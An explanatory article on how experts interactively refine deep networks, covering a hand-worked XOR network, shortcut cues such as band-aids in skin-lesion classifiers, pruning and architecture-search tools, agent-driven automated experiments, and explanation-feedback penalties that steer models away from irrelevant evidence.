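# Interactive refinement of deep networks: how experts change a model, read the result and test what it means

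## What interactive refinement is and how a network computes its output

In interactive refinement of a deep network, a person changes part of the network or its training, looks at how the outputs respond, and uses what they know about the task to choose the next change. A deep network is a program that turns input numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an answer through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its developers fit the constants in that arithmetic to examples rather than choosing them by hand. The person refining the network may be one of those developers, or a doctor or chemist who knows little about networks but a lot about what a right answer should be based on.

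A dermatologist checking a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes, on photographs of skin lesions might find that its accuracy is good but that it seems to call a lesion benign whenever there is a colored band-aid next to it. This suspicion is reasonable because *Ensuring medical AI safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used collection of such photographs in which band-aids appear near benign lesions, and rulers and skin markers appear near malignant ones. A cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails elsewhere is called a shortcut. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists others from medical imaging. Classifiers have used chest drains as a cue for a collapsed lung, although a drain is part of the treatment and so marks patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. In one dataset, the identity of the scanner predicted the hip-fracture labels perfectly.

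The dermatologist does not yet know whether the classifier uses the band-aid. A network's internal values can carry information about a cue without that information affecting the answer. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls the presence of this information cue encoding and its effect on the answer cue reliance. To show reliance, someone has to change the cue while keeping the clinical content fixed, for instance by comparing the same lesion with and without the band-aid. If the answer flips, the dermatologist will want to correct the classifier, and the ways to do that depend on which parts of a network can be changed.

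### A network small enough to work by hand

A network is built from units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The result for a particular input is the unit's activation. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous one as its input. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

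A standard teaching example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single threshold unit cannot compute it. Such a unit outputs 1 when w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR, the unit would need b ≤ 0 (both inputs are 0), w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0 (one input is 1), and w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0 (both inputs are 1). Adding the two middle conditions gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, so w1 + w2 + b > −b ≥ 0, which contradicts the last condition.

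One hidden layer of two units is enough to get around this. The following network is a slight simplification of one that Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, take from an earlier textbook:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

All four weights into the hidden layer are 1. The bias of h2 is −1, and the weights from the hidden layer to the output y are 1 and −2. (The textbook version also applies a ReLU to y, which makes no difference here because y never falls below zero.) There are only four possible inputs:

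| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ReLU(0) = 0 | ReLU(−1) = 0 | 0 − 2·0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | ReLU(2) = 2 | ReLU(1) = 1 | 2 − 2·1 = 0 |

The hidden units in this network are easy to describe in words. The activation of h1 is the number of inputs that are on. The activation of h2 is zero unless both inputs are on, and the output subtracts twice that activation to cancel the 2 from h1. "Both inputs on" is a simple example of a feature, a pattern in the activations that responds to something a person may be able to name. In a large network, finding such a pattern and naming it correctly is most of the difficulty.

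The middle two rows have identical hidden activations, (1, 0), so the information about which input was on is lost after the hidden layer. No change to the output weights could make the network produce different outputs for the two cases. In a network of any size, an expert who intervenes at a late layer can only work with the information that earlier layers have kept.

### Loss, training and held-out data

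A person picked the weights in the XOR example, but in practice training finds them by reducing the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. Suppose the weight from h2 to y had started at −1 instead of −2, with everything else the same. For the input (1, 1), the network would output 2 − 1 = 1, but the right answer is 0. If the loss is squared error, it is (1 − 0)² = 1 for this input.

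Gradient descent, the usual training method, first computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Here the gradient is 2 × (1 − 0) × h2 = 2. The method then multiplies the gradient by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.25, the weight goes from −1 to −1.5, the output drops to 0.5 and the loss to 0.25. A second step takes the weight to −1.75 and the loss to about 0.06, and further steps bring the weight closer to −2. The other three inputs contribute nothing to this weight's gradient, since h2 is zero for all of them. Real training adjusts millions or billions of weights together, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient for each, starting at the output and going back layer by layer.

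A classifier usually has one output score per class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. Scores of 2 for "benign" and 0 for "malignant" become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, which is about 0.13 if the lesion is benign and 2.13 if it is malignant. The loss depends only on this probability, so training will strengthen weights that respond to band-aids if they lower the loss, even though a band-aid is a bad reason for a classification.

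A low loss on the training examples may mean only that the network has memorized them. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and measure accuracy on this held-out data. They also use held-out examples to choose the settings that gradient descent does not learn, such as the number of layers, the number of units in each layer and the learning rate. Jurafsky and Martin call these settings hyperparameters. A network's configuration is everything about it that a person can set: the hyperparameters and, after training, the weights and activations.

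Accuracy on held-out photographs won't reveal the shortcut the dermatologist is checking for if those photographs come from the same clinics as the training photographs. The same band-aids appear beside the same kind of benign lesion, so a classifier that relies on the band-aids scores at least as well as one that relies on the skin.

### Understanding, diagnosis, refinement

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models*, introduced the usual division of the work into understanding, diagnosis and refinement. Understanding means finding out why a model behaves as it does and why models differ from each other. Diagnosis means finding out why training fails to converge (settle on a stable solution) or ends in poor performance. In refinement, experts use what they have learned to make the model more accurate or more robust. The three steps form a loop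 because experts then need to understand the refined model.

Their examples are mostly visual tools. For understanding, they describe a plot that draws each test image as a point according to its hidden activations. The classes are mixed together before training and separate afterwards. Many of the misclassified images, including a handwritten 3 that looks much like a 5, appear among points of another class. Squares, a tool for diagnosis, draws every example as a small box, colored by its class and textured according to whether the classifier got it right. For refinement, one system let a user pick training examples from a tree that groups similar images. The user chose 43, some from the core of the tree and some from the ends of its branches, and the classifier trained on them reached 97.43% accuracy. That is striking for so few examples, but a comparison with 43 examples drawn at random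 would be needed to know how much of the accuracy came from the user's choices.

The 2017 definition of diagnosis starts from a model that visibly performs badly. The dermatologist's classifier is a harder case because it shows no such failure. Pahde and colleagues work with Reveal2Revise, a loop built for this case. Its steps are to reveal the unwanted cue, model how the network represents it, revise the network and, as a separate step, evaluate it again.

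In *Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning*, Choo and Liu (2018) define refinement as interactively bringing expert knowledge into the improvement of a deep learning model, through a rich set of user interactions. They also call this steering, a word that has since gained a narrower meaning, which is raising or lowering a feature while the model runs. The first open research opportunity they list is injecting human knowledge into networks that otherwise learn from data alone, and they add that people should be able to verify that the model follows this knowledge. Their example is a driving model under the rule that it must never hit a person it has recognized in the scene. Imposing such a rule in training is no evidence that the trained model obeys it, so checking this is a separate task.

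The loop has its origins in earlier work on interactive machine learning. In *Interactive Machine Learning*, Fails and Olsen (2003) let users train an image classifier by painting on pictures, then view and correct its classifications. In *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, they modified standard learning algorithms to respond quickly because the user was waiting for each result.

Deep networks made that wait much longer. Choo and Liu wrote that many models take hours to days to train, and proposed showing experts meaningful partial results during training. A fast loop is still the aim, though. *MolExplain* (2026), which presents a tool for predicting molecular properties, describes a shift across scientific AI from explaining a finished model's output toward letting specialists form a hypothesis, change something and look again within the same interface.

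### Four places to act

An expert can intervene at four places, which differ considerably in how long the change lasts and how soon its effect appears.

| Where the expert acts | What changes | How long the change lasts | How fast the result appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Layers, units, activation functions, training settings | For the life of the network trained that way | After training: almost at once in a toy network, hours to days in many real ones |
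| Training signal | Examples, labels, or a penalty in the loss for using the wrong evidence; through these, the weights | Until further training alters the weights | After retraining, or after a shorter round of extra training (fine-tuning) |
| Named concepts | The value the model has predicted for a concept such as "irregular border" | For that one input, unless the correction also goes into training | At once, since only the later layers have to run again |
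| Trained internals | Activations (steering, ablation) or weights (weight edit) | Steering and ablation: while someone applies them. Weight edit: until someone changes the weights again | The next time the model runs, once the expert has found what to change |

Changing a network's design gives the dermatologist little direct control over how it treats a band-aid. A network with fewer layers may detect the band-aid as easily as one with more. But design is where a newcomer can most easily see how a change affects the result, for example in TensorFlow Playground, a web page for experimenting with very small networks.

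The training signal is the more obvious place to intervene. Developers could remove or alter the photographs with band-aids and retrain the model. Pahde and colleagues accept that this works, but point out that it requires the full training set, can take a lot of computation and may discard useful information, so it is often infeasible when a model is refined many times. Fine-tuning with an added penalty takes less computation. An expert or a partly automated tool marks the band-aid, and the penalty raises the loss whenever the prediction is sensitive to that region.

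An expert can correct a named concept only if the model has one, and an ordinary classifier does not. A concept bottleneck model is built for this kind of correction. It predicts named concepts first, then computes its answer from them.

Changing a trained network's internals requires no further training. One method that Pahde and colleagues review estimates the direction in the activations that corresponds to the artifact and removes that component each time the model makes a prediction. This can cause what they call "collateral damage". In melanoma detection, they note, color patterns that indicate a lesion may be entangled in the network with natural variation in skin tone, so suppressing one may weaken the other. Although this is the fastest kind of change, its effects still have to be checked on many patients, which is slow.

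### Who the present tools serve

Most people who direct a model today never work with its internals. *A Design Space for Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models* (2026) examines a collection of interfaces for image generators and finds that users act mainly through text prompts and images that guide the result. The interfaces that do expose part of the model most often expose its feature maps (grids of activations) or small sets of add-on weights.

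*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent classification of tools that do expose a model's internals. It sorts interfaces along four dimensions. The first is what the user does: inspect internal values without altering them, steer behavior up or down a continuous scale, or edit, which here covers any targeted change to weights or activations, including ablation. The second is which part of the model the user reaches, such as activations, components, circuits (small subnetworks that carry out one behavior) or weights. The third is what that part is taken to represent, such as a concept or information about the user. The fourth is the purpose, which ranges from understanding the mechanism to auditing and control.

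Huang and colleagues place eleven existing interfaces on this map. Four only allow inspection, three add steering and four allow editing. None of them targets weights, so every change they offer is to activations, components or circuits. The eleven are examples, not a complete list, so the counts can show a tendency at most.

Most of these tools are for auditors and safety researchers, who already understand neural networks. Three are for lay users, and only one of those, TalkTuner, lets the user change anything. It shows the demographic attributes that a chatbot's activations encode about the user and lets the user adjust them.

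*Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) sorts the audience for visual analytics tools into model developers, model users and non-experts, ranked by how much they know about deep learning. The dermatologist fits none of these groups well. She may rank near the bottom, but she knows the one thing the classifier's developers don't, that a band-aid is no evidence about the lesion beside it.

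## Changing the architecture and training settings

Design choices give the dermatologist little control over the band-aid problem, but people who build networks spend much of their time on such choices. Their routine is a good introduction to refinement in general. For *Ablate, Variate, and Contemplate*, Cashman, Perer and colleagues (2019) interviewed four experienced model builders about how they work. Three said they start a new task with a network they already know performs well, often one from the literature, and then adjust it. Three also described ablation studies, in which they remove one part at a time and retrain, and then replace or resize the parts that turned out to matter little.

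As a procedure, the routine has five steps:

1. Choose a baseline, and save a copy of it along with its score on held-out data. One of the four builders prefers a small baseline, because small networks train faster and seem more stable.
2. Change one thing. If someone adds a layer and lowers the learning rate at the same time, the result says nothing about either change alone.
3. Train the changed network. Starting again from random weights tests the new design by itself. Continuing from the trained weights is faster, but the result then depends partly on the training that came before the change.
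4. Compare the two networks on the same held-out examples, after the same amount of training.
5. Keep the change, or go back to the saved copy.

### Trying it on a toy network

TensorFlow Playground lets anyone go through these steps in seconds on a very small network that trains in the browser while the user watches. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) presents it as a tool for people who want a feel for neural networks without writing code. The network takes the coordinates of a point in a square, x1 and x2, and learns to sort the points into two classes or to predict a value for each.

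The user chooses one of four artificial datasets, ranging from two well-separated clusters to two interleaved spirals, and can add noise to it. The other controls set the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, the activation function, the learning rate, the batch size (the number of examples in each gradient step) and regularization, a penalty on large weights that discourages the network from fitting noise.

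Each unit appears as a box containing a heatmap of its activation at every point of the square. The lines between boxes show the weights, with thickness for size and color for sign. A larger heatmap shows the output, and a curve shows the loss over time. When a network has more units than the task requires, a user can often see that one hidden unit has learned the whole classification and that many others hardly affect the result.

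Users can also change the inputs, for example by adding the product x1·x2. A single unit can then compute XOR without a hidden layer, because x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four XOR inputs. Someone who knows that the answer depends on a combination of two measurements can sometimes add that combination as an input, so that the network doesn't have to learn it.

Bad settings are also instructive. Smilkov and colleagues show a network that failed completely because its learning rate was set to the maximum. The XOR network with two hidden units shows how this happens. If w is the weight from h2 to the output, the network outputs 2 + w for the input (1, 1), where the right answer is 0. With squared error as the loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error by 1 − 2 × (learning rate). At the rate of 0.25 used earlier, the error halves with every step, and at 0.5 it disappears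 in one. If the error starts at 1, a rate of 1 makes it alternate between 1 and −1 forever, and a rate of 1.5 makes it grow to −2, then 4, then −8.

The lesson about learning rates also holds for large networks, although training breaks down at different values. Other lessons may not carry over. The heatmaps work because the network has only two inputs. A color photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072, and no picture can show how a unit responds to every combination of their values. In the Playground, a user who doubts a result can run the same design again right away, but a large network can take days to train. The artificial datasets also contain no shortcuts, so a user will never see a network improve its score by relying on one. Smilkov and colleagues leave open whether a similar tool could help researchers, whose work often needs more data and computing power than a browser offers. Their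 evidence that the Playground teaches well consists of people's reactions, including onlookers who laughed and gasped as a network had trouble separating the spirals. They did not test whether users went on to make better choices for real networks.

### Adding a filter during training

Chung, Suh and colleagues (2016) tried to offer similar control over a more realistic network while it was still training. Their system, *ReVACNN*, works with convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of that time. A layer in such a network consists of filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image and produce a map of how strongly each location matches a pattern. Users could add or delete filters with a click. The filters jittered on the screen, and those whose weights were changing most moved the most.

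The main demonstration uses a network with three convolutional layers of 20 filters each, written 20-20-20, which classifies small photographs into ten classes. Its loss fell below 1.19. When Chung and colleagues trained a 20-20-21 network, which has one more filter in the last convolutional layer, from scratch, its loss never went below 1.48. They then returned to the 20-20-20 network, added the extra filter after 15 epochs (passes through the training data), when the loss had leveled off, and continued training. The resulting 20-20-21 network kept what they call a relatively good loss, though they give no figure, and at times its accuracy rose slightly. A network that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to a probability of about 0.23 for the right class, and 1.19 to about 0.30.

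Chung and colleagues have too little evidence for their conclusion that the larger network is harder to train from scratch and that this shows the value of editing a network during training. A 20-20-21 network can compute anything that a 20-20-20 network can, because the extra filter can be given no influence on the output. The larger design therefore allows a loss at least as low, so something in training must have kept the network from reaching it. Training depends on the random starting weights and usually on the order of the examples. Chung and colleagues mention no repeat runs, so the 20-20-21 network may simply have had poor starting weights.

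Suppose the final loss of the same design varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.15. Two runs would then differ by 0.29 or more, the gap between 1.48 and 1.19, about one time in six. The real variation could be larger or smaller, and one run per design isn't enough to estimate it. To attribute the difference to the edit, an experimenter would need enough runs of each design for a statistical test. They would also need to train 20-20-20 networks for just as long without the new filter, since the slight gain in accuracy could come from the extra training.

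It is less surprising that a trained network can take on a new unit without getting worse. If the unit's outgoing weights start at zero, the output does not change at all. Chung and colleagues do not say how they set the new filter's weights, and they leave careful initialization to future work, but the XOR network is enough to show the principle. Suppose that training has reached y = h1 − 1.5·h2, so that the input (1, 1) gives 0.5 instead of 0. Now add a third hidden unit, h3 = ReLU(x1), with an outgoing weight v = 0:

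y = h1 − 1.5·h2 + 0·h3

All four outputs are the same as before. For the input (1, 1), the gradient for v is 2 × 0.5 × h3 = 1, so with a learning rate of 0.25 the first step changes v to −0.25, and the new unit begins to affect the output. The gradient for the weight from x1 to h3 contains v as a factor, so it is zero in the first step and this weight starts to change only in the second.

The weights into the new unit must not also be zero, because then h3 would be 0 for every input, all of the unit's gradients would be 0, and it would never learn.

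### Removing filters

If a unit's activation is zero for every input, removing the unit changes nothing. DeepEyes helps developers find such units during training. *CNNPruner* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a tool for improving a network's structure based on how active its filters are. In a small network for handwritten digits, DeepEyes showed its developers that half of the 20 filters in the first layer hardly responded to anything. They cut that layer to 10 filters and a later one from 500 units to 100, and accuracy stayed at 98.2%. In a network that detects dividing cells in tumor tissue, they removed an entire layer and accuracy stayed at 95.9%. The researchers who had built this network replied that they had reached the same conclusion themselves after several blind modifications.

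Most filters do at least something, so anyone who wants a smaller network has to decide which ones it can spare. CNNPruner, the system that Li and colleagues built, supports this process, called pruning. It ranks the filters by an estimate of how much the loss L would change without them:

sensitivity = |f × ∂L/∂f|

Here f is the filter's output and ∂L/∂f is the rate at which the loss changes with that output. The estimate avoids having to remove each filter in turn and measure the loss again, but it assumes that the loss changes linearly with the filter's output. In the XOR network with y = h1 − 1.5·h2, the loss for the input (1, 1) is 0.25. Removing h2 would raise the output to 2 and the loss to 4, an increase of 3.75, but the formula gives only |1 × 2 × 0.5 × (−1.5)| = 1.5. Once training has brought the weight on h2 to −2, the loss and its gradient are both zero, so the formula gives h2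 a score of zero even though the network cannot compute XOR without it. Real classifiers rarely reach a loss of exactly zero, so the failure is usually less extreme. Confirming that a filter is dispensable still requires removing it and measuring the network's accuracy.

After each round of removals, CNNPruner fine-tunes the network to recover lost accuracy. Li and colleagues first ran it automatically on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their network had 96 filters and an accuracy of 98.74%, and they wanted the smallest version that stayed above 98.50%. Each round removed about a third of the remaining filters. The network recovered well from the first five rounds, which left it with 14 filters and cut the computation for one image by 97%. After the sixth round, which left 10 filters, 30 epochs of fine-tuning brought accuracy back to only 98.07%, below the limit.

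Li and colleagues conclude that the last network had too few parameters (weights and biases) to keep the original accuracy. They may be right, but the sixth round also removed 4 of 14 filters at once, and the network might have recovered from a smaller cut.

In their second case, the user chose the size of every cut. The network told cats from dogs with an accuracy of 92.76%, and the lowest accuracy allowed was 92.5%. The user removed half of the 2,200 filters in the first round. Accuracy swung widely during the fine-tuning that followed, so the user cut only a quarter in the next round. The user kept cutting until a network fell below the limit, then returned to the last network that had met it and made a smaller cut, using a simple estimate of how many filters were still needed. The final network had 182 filters and an accuracy of 92.64%, or six fewer correct images out of 5,000. Its size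 on disk fell from 26.30 MB to 188 KB.

Automatic halving, followed by the same kind of careful final cut, took 110 epochs of fine-tuning, while the manual approach took 91. Li and colleagues see this as an argument for human intervention, but the person mainly made smaller cuts when accuracy became unstable, and a program could follow that rule too.

Their third case makes a better argument for having a person involved. In a classifier for six kinds of scenes, two rounds of pruning lowered overall accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but accuracy on buildings dropped sharply. The user looked at what the filters in one layer responded to, kept two that the ranking had marked for removal, and removed two others instead. Accuracy on buildings was 87.41% in the first run of this revised plan. Li and colleagues then ran each plan ten times:

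| Average of ten runs | Original plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on buildings | 81.46% | 86.17% |
| Accuracy on all classes | 85.18% | 85.30% |

The first run had been a little lucky, but the improvement for buildings held up. It may still be somewhat overstated, because the user chose the filters by studying test images that the network got wrong because of pruning, and the gain was then measured on the same test set.

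### Choosing among many designs

Cashman and colleagues used their interviews to build REMAP, a tool for people who do not yet have a good baseline. It first assembles 100 small networks at random, following a few rules about layer order, and trains each for ten epochs. This took about four hours on a laptop. The user sees the networks as dots on a plot of accuracy against number of parameters, picks one and asks for changes. An ablation retrains the network once for each layer, with that layer left out. Variations are random changes that the user can restrict to certain layers. Because REMAP retrains after each removal, its ablations show whether a design needs a layer, not whether a trained network is using it.

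The evidence that REMAP finds good designs is a use case that the authors wrote themselves. Leon, an invented data scientist, needs a classifier for graffiti that can run on old phones, and trains it on sketches of ten kinds of objects. He starts with a very small network and tries removing each layer. The best result comes from removing the first max-pooling layer, which shrinks each filter's map by keeping only the largest value in each patch. After ten variations and a few networks designed by hand, he settles on one that is smaller again:

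| Network | Accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Small baseline | 81% | about 1,600 |
| Baseline without its first max-pooling layer | 90% | 11,900 |
| Final choice | 91% | 8,300 |

Two of the original 100 networks had accuracy comparable to that of the final choice, but they needed 16,700 and 412,800 parameters.

Removing the max pooling layer made the network seven times larger, although the layer has no weights of its own. Max pooling on patches of 2 by 2 turns a map of 12 by 12 values into one of 6 by 6. Without it, later layers receive four times as many values, and a fully connected layer needs a weight for each of them. Leon's ablation therefore changed both the pooling and the size of the network, and the jump from 81% to 90% could be due to either. The final network did at least as well with fewer parameters, which suggests that size was not the only factor. However, Cashman and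 colleagues mention no repeat runs here, and a difference of one percentage point between single runs could easily be chance.

They also claim that REMAP finds designs faster and more easily than fully automated search, but they did not run such a search on the same task. Instead, they compared four hours on a laptop with the tens of thousands of hours of processor time that others had used to search for much larger networks.

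The four model builders tried an earlier version of the tool. One of their two tasks was to find a network with fewer than 100,000 parameters for a birdwatching app, in which accuracy on birds and cats mattered most. They managed to choose networks for both tasks, but Cashman and colleagues do not report how accurate these were. All four complained that the controls were too coarse and that REMAP trained many networks they had no interest in. One didn't want it to spend time on designs that were bound to be worse, such as a network without its convolutional layer. In response, Cashman and colleagues let users build networks by hand and select which layers to ablate, both of which Leon does in his story.

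Someone who tries dozens of variants also needs a record of them. *explAIner* (Spinner, Schlegel and colleagues, 2019) added a bar to TensorBoard, a widely used program for monitoring training, where users could save and annotate their findings. It also suggested refinements, but only as written advice. All nine people in the user study liked the record-keeping, but some did not trust the explanations the tool produced. *iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024) arranged experiments as a family tree, with each network linked to the one it came from. In an optional task, the four participants in its study found the layer that had changed between two versions, but saw no major improvement from the change. Detailed records can take up a lot of storage, and iNNspector stored about 70 GB for 18 small networks.

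### Automated search and AI agents

These tools are now mostly of historical interest. They were built for small networks and relied on a person to click through the alternatives, but software can do much of that work. All four experts whom Cashman and colleagues interviewed already believed that a person would not improve on an automated search if the data were clean, the labels correct, and time and computing power sufficient. In 2019 most people lacked the necessary time and computing power. Two well-known searches had taken 1,800 and 3,150 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day).

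In early 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which hands the routine to an AI coding agent. As *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* describes it, a person sets the goal and a fixed measure of success. The agent then edits the training code, runs the experiment, keeps the edit only if the measure improves, and starts again. According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments on a small language model in two days and found 20 changes that improved its training time. The same changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster.

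Keeping every edit that improves the score risks mistaking chance for improvement, as with ReVACNN's single runs, and each new edit repeats that risk. If 100 edits had no effect, chance alone would make the best of them look about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. The test on a larger model is important because changes that were merely lucky would be unlikely to help there. However, all 20 changes were tested together, so some may still be useless.

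The conditions of the search also affect what the agent finds. adlrocha points out in *Auto-research* that each experiment lasts five minutes, so the agent tunes the model for one processor and the results do not transfer to other machines. In one overnight session, halving the batch size produced the largest gain. A smaller batch allows more updates in five minutes, so the change might help less with a longer limit. Another gain came from regularizing a part of the model that skilled developers had left unregularized for months.

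*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) examines whether such agents search for new architectures or just adjust numerical settings. If they only adjusted settings, they would offer little beyond older search methods. In the overnight session, the agent did both, adjusting numerical settings and changing the number of layers.

Classical methods for adjusting settings are still competitive with agents based on language models. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared the two on autoresearch, with the same computing budget for each. When both had to choose from a fixed set of options, the classical methods consistently beat the agents. One of these methods, CMA-ES, repeatedly samples settings and shifts its sampling toward those that worked best. Avoiding settings that ran out of memory mattered more than trying a wide variety. Letting the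 agents edit the code narrowed the gap but didn't close it, even with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The agents had trouble keeping track of the search from one trial to the next, while the classical methods lacked the agents' knowledge of the field. A hybrid called Centaur did best, beating either approach alone even with a very small language model. The comparison used models from early 2026, so its results may not hold for later ones.

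People still have to define what counts as a good network for these searches. Cashman and colleagues write that a person can contribute loose limits on size, a sense of which errors matter more, and knowledge of where the network will run. A strict limit, such as 100,000 parameters, is easy to build into an automated search, but a loose one is harder because people often don't know how much accuracy they would give up for a smaller network until they see the options.

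The dermatologist faces a similar choice about errors. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 lesions are malignant. One classifier misses 30 of these and raises 40 false alarms, so its accuracy is 93%. Another misses only 10 but raises 90 false alarms, so its accuracy is 90%. A search for the highest accuracy will pick the first. If a missed cancer is as bad as ten false alarms, though, the first classifier's errors are as bad as 340 false alarms and the second's are as bad as 190. The search can use this weighting, but someone who knows what happens to patients after each kind of error has to supply it.

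She would also have to check the photographs that the search uses for scoring. If band-aids appear only beside benign lesions in these too, an agent running hundreds of experiments overnight will keep any edit that raises the score by making the model rely on band-aids. To prevent this, she could add photographs of malignant lesions with band-aids beside them before the search begins.

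## Correcting what the network bases its predictions on

The dermatologist may not have any photographs of malignant lesions with band-aids beside them, and she may not suspect band-aids until she sees what the classifier relies on. Explanation feedback is meant for this situation. The expert sees the evidence behind each prediction and corrects that evidence, not just the answer. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, describe the process as a loop:

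1. A program picks an image, and the model classifies it.
2. An explanation method highlights the regions that contributed most to the classification.
3. The expert checks the answer and the regions. If the answer is right but some of the regions are irrelevant, she marks those regions.
4. The program turns her marks into a training signal, which is either a penalty in the loss or a set of new training examples, and trains the model again.
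5. The loop repeats until the model is good enough or the expert runs out of time.

An expert who only corrects labels would miss a prediction that is right for the wrong reason, because its label is already correct.

The highlighting in step 2 is an attribution, a score for how much each region contributed to the output. The simplest kind is the input gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as a pixel's value changes. Grad-CAM produces a coarser heatmap from the last convolutional layer by weighting each filter's map according to its effect on the chosen class's score. LIME hides parts of the image at random, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. All three give estimates of what the model relies on, and some attribution methods fail basic checks.

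### A penalty for using the wrong evidence

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add the expert's marks to the loss:

L = −Σ y·log ŷ + λ·Σ (A · ∂(Σ log ŷ)/∂x)² + λ₂·Σ θ²

The first term is the ordinary prediction loss, where ŷ is the predicted probability of a class and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the second term, x is the value of a pixel, and A is 1 if the expert marked that pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. This term is large when a small change in a marked pixel would change the predicted probabilities. The constant λ sets how much this term counts relative to the prediction loss. The last term is the usual penalty on large values of the network's weights, θ.

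A model with two inputs shows what the penalty does. Suppose x1 describes the lesion and x2 the band-aid, and both equal the label in every training example (+1 for benign, −1 for malignant). The model outputs w1·x1 + w2·x2, and the loss is squared error. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent starting from zero sets both weights to 0.5, because the two inputs are always identical in training and so their weights receive identical updates. For a benign lesion without a band-aid, x1 is 1 and x2 is −1, so the output is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, halfway between the two classes.

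The gradient of this output with respect to x2 is w2, so marking x2 as irrelevant adds a penalty of λ·w2². At weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the prediction loss is zero but the penalty is not. Both are zero only at w1 = 1 and w2 = 0, so training moves there for any positive λ, and the band-aid no longer affects the output. An ordinary penalty on large weights would instead favor 0.5 and 0.5, which have the smallest sum of squares among weights that add up to 1.

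If the held-out data contain the same shortcut as the training data, choosing λ by held-out accuracy favors a value too small to have any effect. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ until the penalty and the prediction loss are about equally large. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a far larger λ the penalty outweighed the prediction loss so much that the model did no better than chance.

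Ross and colleagues' main demonstration uses handwritten digits with a small gray square in one corner. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images. Adding a penalty on the square's pixels raised test accuracy to 96%, the same as the network reaches on digits without squares. This is a best case, because the researchers had placed the squares themselves and could mark every one exactly.

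The same paper also proposes a method for experts who do not know which evidence is wrong. It trains one model, marks the pixels with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and trains another model that has to rely on other pixels. After a few rounds, the expert can choose among models that are similarly accurate for different reasons. On the digits with gray squares, one extra round was enough to recover the baseline accuracy.

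### Adding counterexamples instead

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) introduced CAIPI, another way to use the expert's marks. When she marks a region as irrelevant, CAIPI makes several copies of the image, changes that region in each copy, and adds the copies to the training data with the original label. This works with any kind of model, including those without gradients.

In the example with two inputs, a counterexample is a benign lesion with x1 = 1 and x2 = −1. Fitting it requires w1 − w2 = 1. The original data require w1 + w2 = 1, so the only solution is again w1 = 1 and w2 = 0.

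Schramowski and colleagues list three options for the replacement: random values, an alternative value, or the same region from another training image of the same class. The third would fail here because every benign training example has x2 = 1, so the "counterexample" would be identical to the original.

Test accuracy on pictures of clothing with similar misleading squares was 48% without corrections. Adding one counterexample per training image raised it to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%, the same as with the penalty. A simulated user who never made a mistake supplied the corrections.

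### Sugar beet leaves

Schramowski and colleagues also worked with plant biologists to detect a fungal disease in sugar beet. They used 2,410 hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than ordinary photographs. The images showed leaf discs lying on agar, a nutrient gel. A convolutional network told healthy from infected samples with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 99%, which was suspiciously high for a hard task. Grad-CAM heatmaps showed that for infected samples the network relied on the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar under infected leaves reflected light differently.

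A plant physiologist looked at the predictions and heatmaps and decided that the background is never a valid reason. The researchers turned this rule into a mask for every image and retrained the network with a version of the Ross penalty that acts on the last convolutional layer. So the expert supplied one judgment, and a program did the marking. Afterwards the heatmaps lay on the leaf tissue, often on the disease spots. The researchers had chosen λ by looking at the heatmaps, however, so better heatmaps are weak evidence that the correction worked. A stronger test was to replace the background in the test images:

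| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
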